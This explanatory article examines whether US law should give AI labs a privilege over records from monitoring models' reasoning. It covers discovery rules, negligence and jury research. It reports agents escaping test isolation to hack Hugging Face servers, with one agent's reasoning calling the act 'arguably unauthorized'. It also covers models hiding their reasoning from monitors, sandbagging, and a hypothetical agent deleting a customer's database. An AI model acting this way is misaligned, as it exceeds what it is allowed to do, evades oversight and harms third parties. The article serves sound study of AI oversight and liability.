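# Legal privilege and the incentive to monitor AI models' reasoning for misbehavior

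## What does a lab record when it monitors a model's reasoning, and who can demand the record?

A legal privilege for AI monitoring records is a proposed rule of US law. It would let the companies that build advanced AI models (the "labs", such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) search their models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior and keep their recorded findings out of later lawsuits. The precedent is a 2005 law in which Congress protected certain hospital safety reports in this way, on the theory that people report mistakes more freely when plaintiffs' lawyers can't read the reports. Whether labs need a similar privilege depends partly on what their monitoring records contain and partly on how American courts obtain a company's files.

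### Reading a model's reasoning

Before a "reasoning model" answers a question or takes an action, it writes out intermediate steps, such as what the task requires, what it might try and what went wrong on the last attempt. This text is called its chain of thought. Developers mostly reward the model for a correct final result and don't reward or penalize the chain of thought itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that the text can therefore contain things that training discourages in the model's answers, including an intent to misbehave. The paper had authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

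They gave two reasons to expect useful information in a model's written reasoning. First, models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which use the written text as working memory, so any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps has to pass through it. Second, models tend to write out their reasoning on easier tasks too, though that tendency could fade.

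A monitor is a person or, usually, a second model that reads the transcript and flags suspected misbehavior. Some actions are ambiguous to a monitor that can't see the reasoning behind them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied a new model in September, gives the example of a model that deliberately does badly on a test, which looks the same from the outside as a model that lacks the ability. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions, consistent with the company's earlier results in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025).

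### One transcript, from reasoning to archive

In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, several OpenAI models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent (a model that acts through software tools) wrote in its chain of thought: "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope." It called this "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to pursuing its goal. OpenAI published these lines in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

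No monitor read these transcripts at the time. OpenAI monitored many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not these evaluations. It has since widened the coverage, and its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the process such a transcript would now go through.

The record starts with the transcript, which contains the instructions, the model's reasoning, and each command the agent issued with its result. The monitor reads the transcript and assigns a category of misbehavior and a severity from 0 to 4. OpenAI defines severity 3 as behavior that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system or uploading credentials to an unapproved service. Severity 4 is for acts that seem to be part of a broader plan that conflicts with what the operators want. Using a leaked password against an outside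 company would presumably score at least a 3.

OpenAI's system then notifies security and research staff, within a target of 30 minutes. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. The people on call can end the experiment, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the flag is a false alarm. By this point the lab may have timestamped records of both the automated flag and a person's judgment about it.

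A real alarm leads to an incident file, which can grow large. After the July intrusion, OpenAI reread stored reasoning from earlier training runs and measured how often agents had probed systems they were not supposed to access. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate the findings, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, conducted their own investigation. OpenAI also disclosed that as early as late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the message board.

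Most flags never get that far. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for business customers, says that a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions, and that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate work. When OpenAI had GPT-6 Astra redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks, the monitor raised flags at severity 1 or 2 on 13.62% of the tasks (roughly 7,400), 34 flags at severity 3, and none at severity 4. OpenAI says that severity 4 has only appeared as a false positive or in artificial tests. A lab that monitors widely therefore accumulates thousands of entries suggesting that its product misbehaved, although most are minor and some are wrong.

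How long these records are kept depends on whose traffic they cover. For business customers, OpenAI by default keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, unless the law requires longer or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. These logs can include prompts, responses and the output of automated classifiers. The 30-day schedule does not cover internal research logs, and at least some of those are kept longer, since in August OpenAI quoted reasoning from May 12. Customers also have records of their own. An alert gives them a category and the request's identifiers, and OpenAI advises them to keep those identifiers along with their own records of what the agent did. Some customers have arranged for OpenAI to retain none of their data, and OpenAI cannot give them a detailed explanation of what the monitor detected, according to its article *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*

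### How far to trust the reasoning

A line such as "arguably unauthorized" is weaker evidence than a confession because the written reasoning can leave out what actually influenced the model, but a jury might well treat it as a confession. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers planted an answer in the prompt and checked whether the model acknowledged the hint. It reports that two reasoning models from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, did so about 25% and 39% of the time, respectively.

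Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, ran a broader test on 11 models and found that they mentioned planted hints in 20.7% of ordinary trials. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no clear difference. The figure probably overstates the problem, since Mehta detected mentions by matching keywords, used mostly ordinary chat models, and counted trials in which the hint had no effect on the answer. Mehta also tried to fix this by directly instructing the models to report any hints. They then mentioned every hint in the main experiment, but in a separate check they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none.

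Training can make the text even less informative. OpenAI warned in 2025 that penalizing a model for "bad thoughts" may not stop the bad behavior, and that the model may learn to leave those thoughts out of its written reasoning. OpenAI also found that it had accidentally graded some models' reasoning during training, but concluded that the mistake was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence settled about 80% of the resulting worry.

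Korbak and colleagues wrote that labs showing raw reasoning to users might come under pressure to train it to "look safe" to avoid ordinary legal and reputational trouble, which could make it useless as a warning of misbehavior. The same pressure could arise if the reasoning might be read in court.

Models' reasoning already seems to be getting harder to monitor. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what three leading labs had disclosed up to mid-October. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how much GPT-6 Astra's reasoning reveals. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning that omitted the evidence a monitor needs, and much of the gap closed when the model reasoned at length. Google DeepMind called its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than its past models, though still legible, and Anthropic raised similar concerns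 about its most powerful models. Meanwhile, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced that the company had extended monitoring to all customer use of Astra that involves tools, so the number of records is growing even as the average record reveals less.

### Negligence, discovery and the duty to preserve

A person or company that an AI agent has harmed could sue the lab for negligence. The plaintiff would have to show that the lab owed a duty of reasonable care, fell short of it, and caused the harm as a result. The case would depend heavily on what the lab could have foreseen. In a suit over an incident like the one in July, the plaintiff's lawyers would want everything anyone wrote about that message board in late May, because a warning that a company received and did not act on is strong evidence of carelessness. The same kind of record can also help the defense, since a flag at 2:00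 followed by a pause at 2:20 is good evidence of care.

Plaintiffs rarely have such documents when they file suit. They get them through discovery, in which each side can make the other hand over relevant records. Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows discovery of any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defense and proportionate to the needs of the case, even if it would not be admissible at trial. Lawyers can also question engineers under oath and subpoena outsiders, such as the lab's customers or research groups that examined an incident. Few countries outside the United States give litigants such broad access to an opponent's internal files. Regulators often don't need a lawsuit to get documents. The Federal Trade Commission, for instance, can issue a civil investigative demand for them.

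A lab could object that producing every transcript from a training run would cost far more than the dispute is worth, and a judge might accept a sample or a keyword search instead. Judges also issue protective orders that restrict who may see trade secrets. But neither the cost objection nor a protective order helps a lab much against a request for one flag and the engineer's note on it, which are easy to find and plainly relevant.

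A company may generally delete records on a routine schedule until it reasonably expects a lawsuit, unless a specific law requires it to keep them. It must then preserve whatever might be relevant, and its lawyers issue a "legal hold" that suspends the deletion. If electronic records are then lost because the company failed to take reasonable steps, and they can't be replaced, Rule 37 allows the judge to repair the damage to the other side's case. If the company meant to deprive its opponent of the records, the judge can tell the jury to presume that they were unfavorable to the company, or enter judgment against it.

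Under a 30-day deletion schedule, whether a record survives can depend on when the duty to preserve it begins. A minor flag about an agent's conduct inside its own test environment would seldom lead anyone to expect litigation, so it may be deleted long before the trouble it foreshadowed. If an agent breaks into another company's systems, the hold should begin at once. Courts can also order preservation directly. For a time in 2025, a court order in The New York Times's copyright suit made OpenAI retain ChatGPT conversations and other customer content that it would normally have deleted. Preserving a record is a separate step from producing it, and OpenAI stressed that it was storing the data under a legal hold and that nobody would receive it automatically.

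The duty to preserve applies only to records that exist, so it does not require a lab to run a monitor or write a memo. But a lab that keeps raw transcripts and never searches them is still at risk, because a plaintiff who obtains the transcripts can run their own monitor on them.

### Privilege, confidentiality, safe harbor and immunity

These four words have different meanings, though people who want to shield monitoring records sometimes use them interchangeably. An invented case shows the differences. In April a lab's monitor flags an agent for probing networks outside its test environment. An engineer investigates, writes a two-page memo and closes the flag as low priority. In June the same agent breaks into a shipping company's servers and wipes its bookings. The shipping company sues for negligence, and a state attorney general opens an investigation.

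If a **privilege** covers the flag and the memo, the lab can refuse to hand them over, and the shipping company cannot show them to the jury. The suit still goes ahead. The company has its own server logs, and it can usually question the engineer about what the agent did, because a privilege ordinarily protects a communication or an analysis, while the underlying facts can still be proved by other means. Attorney-client privilege works this way. Whether the attorney general can read the memo depends on how the legislature wrote the privilege.

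**Confidentiality** is a duty not to disclose. If the lab had sent the memo to a government office that promised to keep it secret, the office could not publish it or pass it to a journalist. But a judge could still order the lab to give its own copy to the shipping company, probably under a protective order. This is why the hospital statute makes safety reports privileged as well as confidential.

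A **safe harbor** protects a lab from penalties. Suppose the law exempts from fines any lab that reports a serious flag within three days, as this lab did in April. The attorney general could not fine the lab for the conduct the exemption covers. The exemption does not bind the shipping company, which can still sue and demand the memo. The company can also ask for the lab's report to the government, so a safe harbor on its own may give a plaintiff one more document to request.

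**Immunity** bars the claim, so the judge dismisses the shipping company's suit no matter how damning the memo is, and the company bears its own loss. But immunity doesn't make the memo secret. If the immunity covers only private suits, the attorney general can still demand the memo and act on it. If the shipping company sues the cloud provider whose network the agent passed through, it can subpoena the memo from the lab.

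## How could fear of lawsuits discourage a lab from looking?

The argument for a privilege assumes that a lab's own records make it easier for plaintiffs to win a lawsuit against the lab and increase what the lab must pay if it loses. US negligence law gives that assumption some support, but it also gives labs reasons to look for misbehavior.

### What a warning proves in court

According to Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, ordinary negligence is the only kind of injury claim that clearly applies to AI developers today. Some courts may treat models as defective products, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product. Product liability also wouldn't cover many harms from models that a lab was only using internally. Negligence does cover them, so it is the natural claim for an incident like the July intrusion into Hugging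 Face. But negligence seldom compensates purely financial or emotional losses, so a customer defrauded by an AI sales agent may have no negligence claim against the developer.

A developer can't escape liability just by showing that the model's behavior was hard to predict. Ramakrishnan argues that releasing a system despite a significant risk of unpredictable harm can itself be careless. Ramakrishnan also found no AI developer that had used unpredictability as a defense in a case about a misbehaving model. The developers in those cases all said they had taken reasonable precautions. California has barred defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy for the harm.

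Besides showing that the lab foresaw the danger, a transcript may help prove causation, because it shows which model did what. An engineer's note on a flagged transcript can also support punitive damages, which a jury adds to compensation to punish the defendant. Courts generally reserve these for outrageous conduct, such as consciously disregarding a known and substantial risk, which is hard to prove against a lab that did not know about the risk.

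Ramakrishnan expects fear of such suits to discourage labs from investigating and disclosing risks, and finds this disturbing because society relies heavily on labs to discover those risks. Replacing negligence with strict liability, under which a company pays whether or not it was careless, would not solve the problem, because evidence of guilty knowledge would still increase the damages. But much of the incentive to avoid bad news comes from the market. A company that finds a flaw in its product may lose customers, and a privilege would do little to prevent that.

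Nobody can yet reliably estimate the odds of these suits. Eastland (2026) reported in October, in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, that senior figures in and around the Trump administration prefer existing liability law to new AI safety rules. But there are few precedents on how careful developers must be, or on how to divide the blame between a lab and the customer who deployed its model.

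### Looking, writing, keeping and fixing

Fear of a lawsuit could affect whether a lab runs a monitor, writes down what people conclude from its flags, keeps those records, and fixes the problems. A lab can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might monitor everything but discuss the results only by phone, or keep detailed records of problems it never fixes.

Economists studied a version of this problem in the 1990s, when companies worried that regulators would use their internal pollution audits against them. In *Environmental Self-Auditing*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) modeled the incentive to test for violations separately from the incentive to correct them. They found the conventional remedies inadequate in this model and proposed making fines depend on how the firm had investigated.

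*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) also distinguishes preventive measures, which make wrongdoing harder or less rewarding, from policing measures, which make it more likely that someone will catch the wrongdoer. For a lab, a better-sealed test environment is prevention and a monitor is largely policing. Prevention reduces accidents without producing much evidence against the lab. A monitor can also reduce accidents, but it creates such evidence, so a lab that worries about lawsuits may spend too much on containment and too little on monitoring. The analogy is imperfect because Arlen and Kraakman were writing about employees, whom the threat of punishment can deter.

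### The 6D effect

Written warnings can also make companies more careful, as the AI researcher Stephen Casper argued in a 2023 post, *The 6D effect*. Like supporters of a privilege, Casper assumes that companies avoid discussing risks in writing because plaintiffs struggle to hold a company liable for a risk if they can't prove that it knew. But he argues that this gives employees leverage, because once someone has emailed a warning, ignoring it becomes much more dangerous for the company. He advised people at risky companies to insist on discussing dangers in writing, and urged AI companies to adopt explicit policies of documenting all risk discussions.

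The leverage depends on someone having already found the danger. Managers can't easily stop a worried engineer from sending one email, but they decide whether to install a monitor that will generate thousands of warnings. The 6D effect could make a lab more careful about known dangers but less eager to look for others.

Several people who commented on the post thought that documentation could cause the wrong kind of caution. A railway engineer described a train horn that drivers could sound more softly than the regulations allowed. After someone pointed this out in an email, manufacturers made the horns on new trains louder. The engineer said the change annoyed everyone near the tracks and saved no lives.

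Another commenter doubted that the email adds much. The commenter argued that the engineer could testify to having warned the boss, and that the company could hardly defend itself by citing the lack of records if its own policy had kept people from making them. Someone else disagreed, saying managers would claim not to recall the conversation, which is why whistleblowers work so hard to keep a paper trail.

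Commenters also defended corporate rules against careless emails, because a plaintiff's lawyer can make an innocent worry look damning, and a company that would win in court may settle to avoid the legal bills. One commenter had proposed a plan that seemed legally defensible, but the legal department wanted it kept out of discoverable channels because even winning a lawsuit costs money. These are anecdotes from strangers, but they suggest that even a perfectly careful company could have a motive for silence.

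### Do jurors punish companies for studying a danger?

In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a fire in a Chevrolet Malibu. The award arose partly because the company had analyzed the fire risk and the cost of reducing it. The economist W. Kip Viscusi suspected that jurors were punishing the analysis itself, and he tested this in *Corporate risk analysis* (2000) on almost 500 adults eligible for jury service.

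The participants read about a carmaker that had decided against a safer electrical design. The change would have cost $40 million, or $400 per vehicle, and prevented ten expected deaths. Viscusi told them that the courts had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since corrected the design. They then read standard instructions on punitive damages and decided whether to award any, and how much. Each group got a different account of how the company had made its decision. Viscusi's follow-up with 206 people, published in *Punitive Damages* (2002), added the last two versions shown here. The figures come from his summary in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015).

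| What the company had done | Favored punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No cost-benefit analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000, based on court awards | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the federal car-safety regulator did | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
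| Analysis, plus an explanation of how similar studies had improved safety | 76% | $1 million |

Oddly, the company that valued lives most highly, using the government's figure, received the largest punishment. Viscusi hypothesizes that jurors treated the company's number as a starting point and felt they had to go above it.

The unused staff analysis, the closest match to a lab memo that nobody acted on, tripled the median award. A good explanation brought the award back down to its level with no analysis. So the records might not hurt a lab much if the jury hears a persuasive account of its monitoring program.

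The experiments leave important parts of the argument untested. In every version the company had already lost on compensation, so the results concern the size of the damages and provide little evidence about the odds of losing. Even the company with no analysis "thought there might be some risk", so nobody judged a truly ignorant company. People may also have been offended that a company put a price on human life, which a monitor's flag doesn't do.

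In a reply, *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the psychologist Robert MacCoun took Viscusi's findings at face value but suggested that they might reflect a real clash between cost-benefit analysis and ordinary ideas about blame, in which case the jurors weren't simply making a mistake. He also warned that simulations like these can show that a bias exists but can't measure its size in actual trials. Viscusi had questioned people individually, while juries decide as groups, which are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an accident was more predictable than it was. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi found that state judges made fewer errors about risk than the mock jurors did. MacCoun doubted that relying on judges would help much, since other studies had found hindsight bias in judges too.

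### A hypothetical lab

A simple calculation shows how these effects could discourage monitoring. The numbers are invented. Suppose that a certain kind of accident would cost the victims $500 million. If the lab doesn't monitor its agents, the accident has a 2% chance of happening, and the victims then have a 30% chance of winning in court. The lab's expected cost, meaning the average over many such situations, is

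2% × 30% × $500 million = $3 million.

Now suppose the lab monitors its agents and fixes what it finds, which halves the chance of an accident. Because plaintiffs can obtain the records, their chance of winning rises to 60% and the damages rise by half, to $750 million. The expected cost is now $4.5 million, so the lab has worsened its own legal position by making everyone else safer. If a privilege kept the records out of court and returned the odds and the damages to their original levels, the expected cost would fall to $1.5 million, and the lab would monitor its agents and fix the problems.

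| The lab's situation | Chance of accident | Chance of liability | Damages | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't look | 2% | 30% | $500m | $3m |
| Looks and fixes, no privilege | 1% | 60% | $750m | $4.5m |
| Looks and fixes, with privilege | 1% | 30% | $500m | $1.5m |
| Looks but doesn't fix, no privilege | 2% | 60% | $750m | $9m |
| Looks but doesn't fix, with privilege | 2% | 30% | $500m | $3m |
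| Doesn't look, and courts consider that negligent | 2% | 60% | $500m | $6m |

Fear of lawsuits discourages monitoring here because the records are very harmful in court. They triple what the lab expects to pay per accident, while monitoring only halves the number of accidents. Even without a privilege, monitoring would save the lab money if it prevented more than two-thirds of the accidents, or if the records raised the chance of liability to less than 40% instead of 60%. A chance below 40% is plausible for a lab whose records show quick fixes.

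The assumption about damages may be too low or too high. In Viscusi's experiments, an analysis at least doubled the median total payout, including the $800,000 in compensation, in three versions and left it unchanged in the version with an explanation. If a catastrophe would bankrupt the lab, the records would hardly change what it pays, because it can't pay more than it has.

The model also leaves out the cost of monitoring and any reason to monitor that is unrelated to lawsuits. Labs want their products to work, and many of the people who build them worry about accidents. A lab could easily decide that these reasons outweigh the $1.5 million in extra liability.

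### When not looking is negligent too

The last row of the table changes the answer because negligence law covers not only what a company knew but also what it should have known, which lawyers call constructive knowledge. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews missed a forecast that would have sent them into harbor. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time, but the court held that an entire industry can be careless. Pennsylvania's highest court applied a similar idea to drug companies in 2014, ruling that they breach their duty if they sell a drug with actual or constructive knowledge that it is too harmful for anyone to use.

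If courts treated a failure to monitor AI agents in the same way, the hypothetical lab's chance of liability without monitoring might rise to 60%. Not looking would then have an expected cost of $6 million, compared with $4.5 million for looking and fixing, so the lab would monitor even without privilege. Labs may be moving the legal standard in this direction themselves. OpenAI now monitors all customer use of its Astra model that involves tools, so a competitor that monitors nothing would have to justify that choice. A lab also needs evidence of its precautions to show a jury. When OpenAI answered a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, it pointed to its "thorough testing" before release.

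Causation may be the hardest thing for the plaintiff to prove in such a case. The plaintiff has to show both that the lab should have monitored and that monitoring would have prevented the injury, and the lab will reply that the monitor might have missed the misbehavior. Courts have often relaxed the causation requirement where it would defeat a whole class of deserving plaintiffs, so 60% is not absurd, but it is a guess about a question courts have not yet decided.

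Ramakrishnan proposes changes that would reduce a lab's incentive to stay ignorant. Courts could let a plaintiff reach the jury by showing that a model had clearly malfunctioned, without further evidence of carelessness. Plaintiffs would then depend less on internal records, so a lab would benefit less from having none. Legislatures could also impose extra damages on developers that failed to investigate or disclose the harms they caused. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such reform can fully offset the perverse incentives, and wants independent parties to have legal power to check that labs are investigating properly.

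Willful blindness is a narrower doctrine that matters most for claims that require actual knowledge, which ordinary negligence does not. The law treats a willfully blind defendant as if it knew the fact it avoided. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case, the Supreme Court said that a defendant is willfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoids confirming it. A lab that switched off a monitor after a week of alarming flags might meet this test, but a lab that never built one probably wouldn't unless it already strongly suspected the particular problem.

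Penalties for destroying evidence discourage labs from discarding records, but the law does the least to protect the decision to write things down in the first place. Suppose an engineer reads a worrying flag and discusses it with a colleague in person, leaving no written record of the conversation. The lab has looked, and nobody has destroyed anything. A plaintiff could question both people under oath two years later, but only about what they still remembered. So even if constructive knowledge pushes labs to run monitors, fear of lawsuits could still leave them with flags and no frank written analysis of what the flags meant.

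### The incentive to fix

A privilege lowers the expected cost of looking for problems, but it also weakens the lab's financial incentive to fix the ones it finds. Without a privilege, a lab that has found a problem faces an expected cost of $9 million if it does nothing and $4.5 million if it fixes the problem, so the fix saves it $4.5 million. With a privilege, those costs fall to $3 million and $1.5 million, so the fix saves only $1.5 million.

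Suppose the fix costs $2 million. A lab that has looked will pay for it if it has no privilege, but a lab with a privilege will not if it cares only about liability, and the public will face the same 2% risk as if nobody had looked. In this example, the privilege improves safety only when the fix costs less than $1.5 million. A legal requirement to monitor, with no privilege attached, would do better if the lab obeyed it and kept honest records, because the lab would then pay for any fix costing up to $4.5 million.

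Arlen and Kraakman rejected the environmental audit privileges that many states had adopted by the mid-1990s because they concluded that the privileges didn't create proper incentives to monitor, investigate and report. They preferred high penalties, with reductions for firms that do all three. Even a firm that met every duty would pay a substantial amount for the harm.

The privilege need not backfire. Guerrero and Innes studied state environmental laws from 1989 to 2003 and found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce pollution, while broader immunity increased it. Firms presumably had other reasons to fix at least some of the problems they found.

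A legislature could also make the protection depend on how a company responds to the risks it finds. Viscusi would stop plaintiffs from introducing a company's risk analysis if the analysis followed government methods and showed that a safety measure wasn't worth its cost. If the analysis showed that the measure was worthwhile and the company skipped it anyway, the company would lose the protection. An equivalent rule for labs would protect the file on a flag that the lab had investigated and acted on, but leave an ignored warning open to discovery. Most flags don't deserve action, so someone would still have to decide which ones do.

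### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a lab's agents complete 10 million runs, of which 1,000 involve real misbehavior. A monitor that catches 80% of the bad runs produces 800 true flags and misses 200. If it also flags 0.1% of the good runs, it adds about 10,000 false flags. Only about 7% of its flags are then true, even though it correctly clears about 99.9% of the good runs. These numbers are also invented, but the false-alarm rate is plausible. In OpenAI's test on past coding tasks, the monitor raised severity-3 flags on about 0.06% of tasks, counting true and false flags together.

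After an accident, the plaintiff's lawyers can search all 10,800 flags for the ones that most resemble what happened. They may well find one that an engineer dismissed in a few minutes. The engineer may have been right to dismiss it on the evidence available that day, but the jury will read it knowing about the accident. Reviewing every flag would take 1,800 hours at ten minutes each, and a lab that reviewed only a sample would have to explain why it skipped the relevant one.

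The lab can reduce the number of flags by making the monitor less sensitive. Suppose a stricter threshold cuts the false flags to 1,000 but catches only half of the bad runs. Reviewers would have far fewer flags to check, but the number of bad runs that nobody notices would rise from 200 to 500. An outsider would have trouble telling whether a lab made this change because its engineers were getting too many useless alerts or because its lawyers disliked the archive.

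False alarms can also help the defense. A lab could argue that a single flag was a poor warning because more than nine in ten flags turned out to be false alarms. To prove that rate, it would need to have reviewed the flags and recorded the results.

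## Would existing privileges protect records of model reasoning?

US law lets companies withhold some internal records from plaintiffs, but the two main protections cover legal advice and preparation for lawsuits, and most monitoring of a model's reasoning involves neither.

Suppose a furniture retailer uses a lab's coding agent. On March 3, while the agent is doing engineering work for the lab itself, a monitor flags a transcript in which the agent reasons that the quickest way to clear an error is to delete the database and rebuild it. An engineer sees that this was only a test database and closes the flag. On March 24, the agent encounters a similar error at the retailer, reasons the same way, and deletes the live database of customer orders. The retailer sues the lab for negligence and breach of contract. The retailer's lawyers ask for the transcripts of both runs, the flag, the engineers'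 chat, the lab's root-cause report, and a memo in which the lab's lawyer assesses its liability.

A court would probably order the lab to hand over the transcripts, the flag and most of the chat, but would let it withhold the lawyer's memo. The lab might also have to hand over the root-cause report, depending on how it organized its investigation.

### What the two protections require

**Attorney-client privilege** protects a communication between a client and a lawyer if they meant to keep it confidential and did so, and if its purpose was to obtain or give legal advice. Federal judge Sidney Stein restated these requirements in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). When the client is a company, communications between its lawyers and ordinary employees can also be privileged. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), a drug company's lawyers questioned employees about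 possibly illegal payments, and the Supreme Court held that the answers were privileged.

Company records often have both a legal and a business purpose. In those cases, most courts ask which purpose was primary, according to Eichen, Leong and Chuks-Okeke in *Applying legal privilege protection for red teaming, assessing generative AI systems*. The Supreme Court had a chance to clarify this test in 2023 but dismissed the case without deciding it, according to the news column *Appeals court halts 'shockwave' attorney-client privilege ruling*.

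**Work-product protection** covers documents that a company or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation, even if an engineer writes them. The protection is weaker, however, because a plaintiff can obtain factual material by showing a substantial need for it and no practical way to get the equivalent elsewhere. Courts protect a lawyer's opinions and strategy much more strongly.

Neither rule protects the underlying facts. Eichen and colleagues warn that a plaintiff's lawyers can question employees about a fact even if the employees learned it only from a privileged report.

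The rules also vary by jurisdiction. In a federal lawsuit over state-law claims like the retailer's, state law governs attorney-client privilege and federal law governs work-product protection.

### The transcripts and the flag

The lab has almost no argument for withholding the transcripts, because the agent wrote them in the course of ordinary work, no lawyer asked for them, and nobody expected a lawsuit at the time.

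Judges have rejected privilege claims over similar material in at least two cases. In *United States v. Heppner*, a financial executive facing fraud charges had used Anthropic's Claude to prepare documents that he later sent to his lawyers. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled in February 2026 that the documents were not protected. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) reports that one reason was Claude's privacy policy, under which users' inputs were not confidential. In October 2025, the court in the OpenAI copyright case rejected a privilege claim over a spreadsheet of prompts and model outputs. OpenAI said that its employees and lawyers had created the prompts after in-house counsel told them to work together on copyright compliance. *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* (Favro) explains that the spreadsheet had no confidentiality label and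 no comments from lawyers, and that two entries suggesting someone should contact a lawyer were not enough to make it privileged.

The lab would have a better objection if the run it flagged on March 3 had belonged to a different customer. A party to a lawsuit only has to produce records in its possession, custody or control. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination suit against a maker of hiring software, the court found that Workday did not control its customers' job-applicant data, because its contracts gave it no right to obtain that data on demand. In *AI Governance*, Favro suggests that other companies write similar limits into their contracts. This argument would probably be harder to make for a lab that had already run its own monitor over the customer's transcript.

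A privilege claim over the flag has the same weaknesses as one over the transcripts. The monitor produced the flag automatically, three weeks before the deletion, and the lab runs the monitor for a business purpose, to catch misbehaving agents. The lab might try to strengthen its claim by putting its lawyers in charge of monitoring, and another part of the *Mobley* ruling gives that approach some support.

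Derek Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every application failed because its AI screening discriminated against him. His lawyers wanted the data, code and results from Workday's tests of its software for bias. They argued that data scientists' technical work does not become privileged just because a lawyer oversees it. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled that the data, code and results were all privileged. Maatman, Brown and Underwood recount in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that Workday had shown that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests existed to support legal advice, and that it had never submitted the data to a regulator. Workday had also restricted access to people who needed the tests to give that advice.

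Beeler did not extend the privilege to raw applicant data. She relied on an earlier court's reasoning that a lawyer's choices about what data to compile and how to analyze it can reveal the lawyer's thinking. A district judge upheld her ruling in June, and Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed* calls it the most detailed federal treatment so far of privilege over AI bias tests. Courts do not seem to have ruled yet on whether privilege covers a lab's monitoring flags or chain-of-thought logs.

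A live monitor would have trouble meeting the *Mobley* conditions. Staff need a serious flag so they can stop the agent, not so they can give legal advice, and the flag would come too late if a lawyer had to select the data first. The ruling would be more useful for a one-time study, such as a lawyer-designed search of old transcripts to find out whether the lab's agents were breaching its contracts.

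A law that required monitoring could further weaken the privilege claim. Houston Harbaugh, a firm that defends employers, points out that rules pushing companies toward routine bias audits help plaintiffs argue that the audits have a business purpose. Material a company prepares for a regulator is also less likely to be privileged.

Even if a lab established a privilege over its flags, it would have to give up some of that protection to use them in its own defense. In a copyright suit that music publishers brought against Anthropic, a court treated lawyers' prompts for testing an AI model as protected opinion work product. But once a party planned to have witnesses testify about the tests, it had to produce all the prompts and outputs that its investigators and witnesses had used, including unsuccessful attempts. Prompts that lawyers wrote and never gave to those witnesses stayed protected.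 By the same logic, if a lab told a jury that nine in ten of its flags were false alarms, it would probably have to let the plaintiff examine all the flags behind that number.

### The engineers' chat

On March 24, one engineer writes in a Slack channel that the same thing came up three weeks ago. Another replies that someone should ask the legal department. A third then asks the lab's lawyer, in the same channel, whether the contract requires the lab to tell its other customers. The retailer would probably get the first two messages, but the third message and the lawyer's answer should be privileged.

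The October 2025 ruling against OpenAI supports this division. At its general counsel's direction, OpenAI had set up a Slack channel for seeking and giving legal advice about copyright and its products. The court refused to treat the whole channel as privileged and examined each message separately. It also ordered OpenAI to produce most of the disputed messages from other discussions, including some about model safety and training. In a few of these, employees considered not following legal advice but didn't say what the advice was, so the messages revealed nothing privileged. The court let OpenAI redact passages that repeated its lawyers' advice.

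So adding a lawyer to the channel or labeling it "privileged" would do little to protect the most damaging message in the database case, an engineer's remark that the lab had seen the problem before. That remark is a statement of fact from one colleague to another.

### The root-cause report

The closest precedents for the lab's report come from data breaches. After hackers stole customer data from the retailer Target in 2013 and the bank Capital One in 2019, each company's outside lawyers hired a security firm to investigate. The magistrate judge in *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (Keyes, 2015) let Target withhold most of the disputed emails he reviewed about the investigation. But Capital One had to hand over its investigator's report. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Court Compels the Production of Cybersecurity Firm's Incident Response Report* (2020)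 describes the facts that counted against the bank.

| | Target | Capital One |
|---|---|---|
| Who investigated for the lawyers | A separate team from Verizon, plus an internal task force | Mandiant, which the bank already had under contract for such work |
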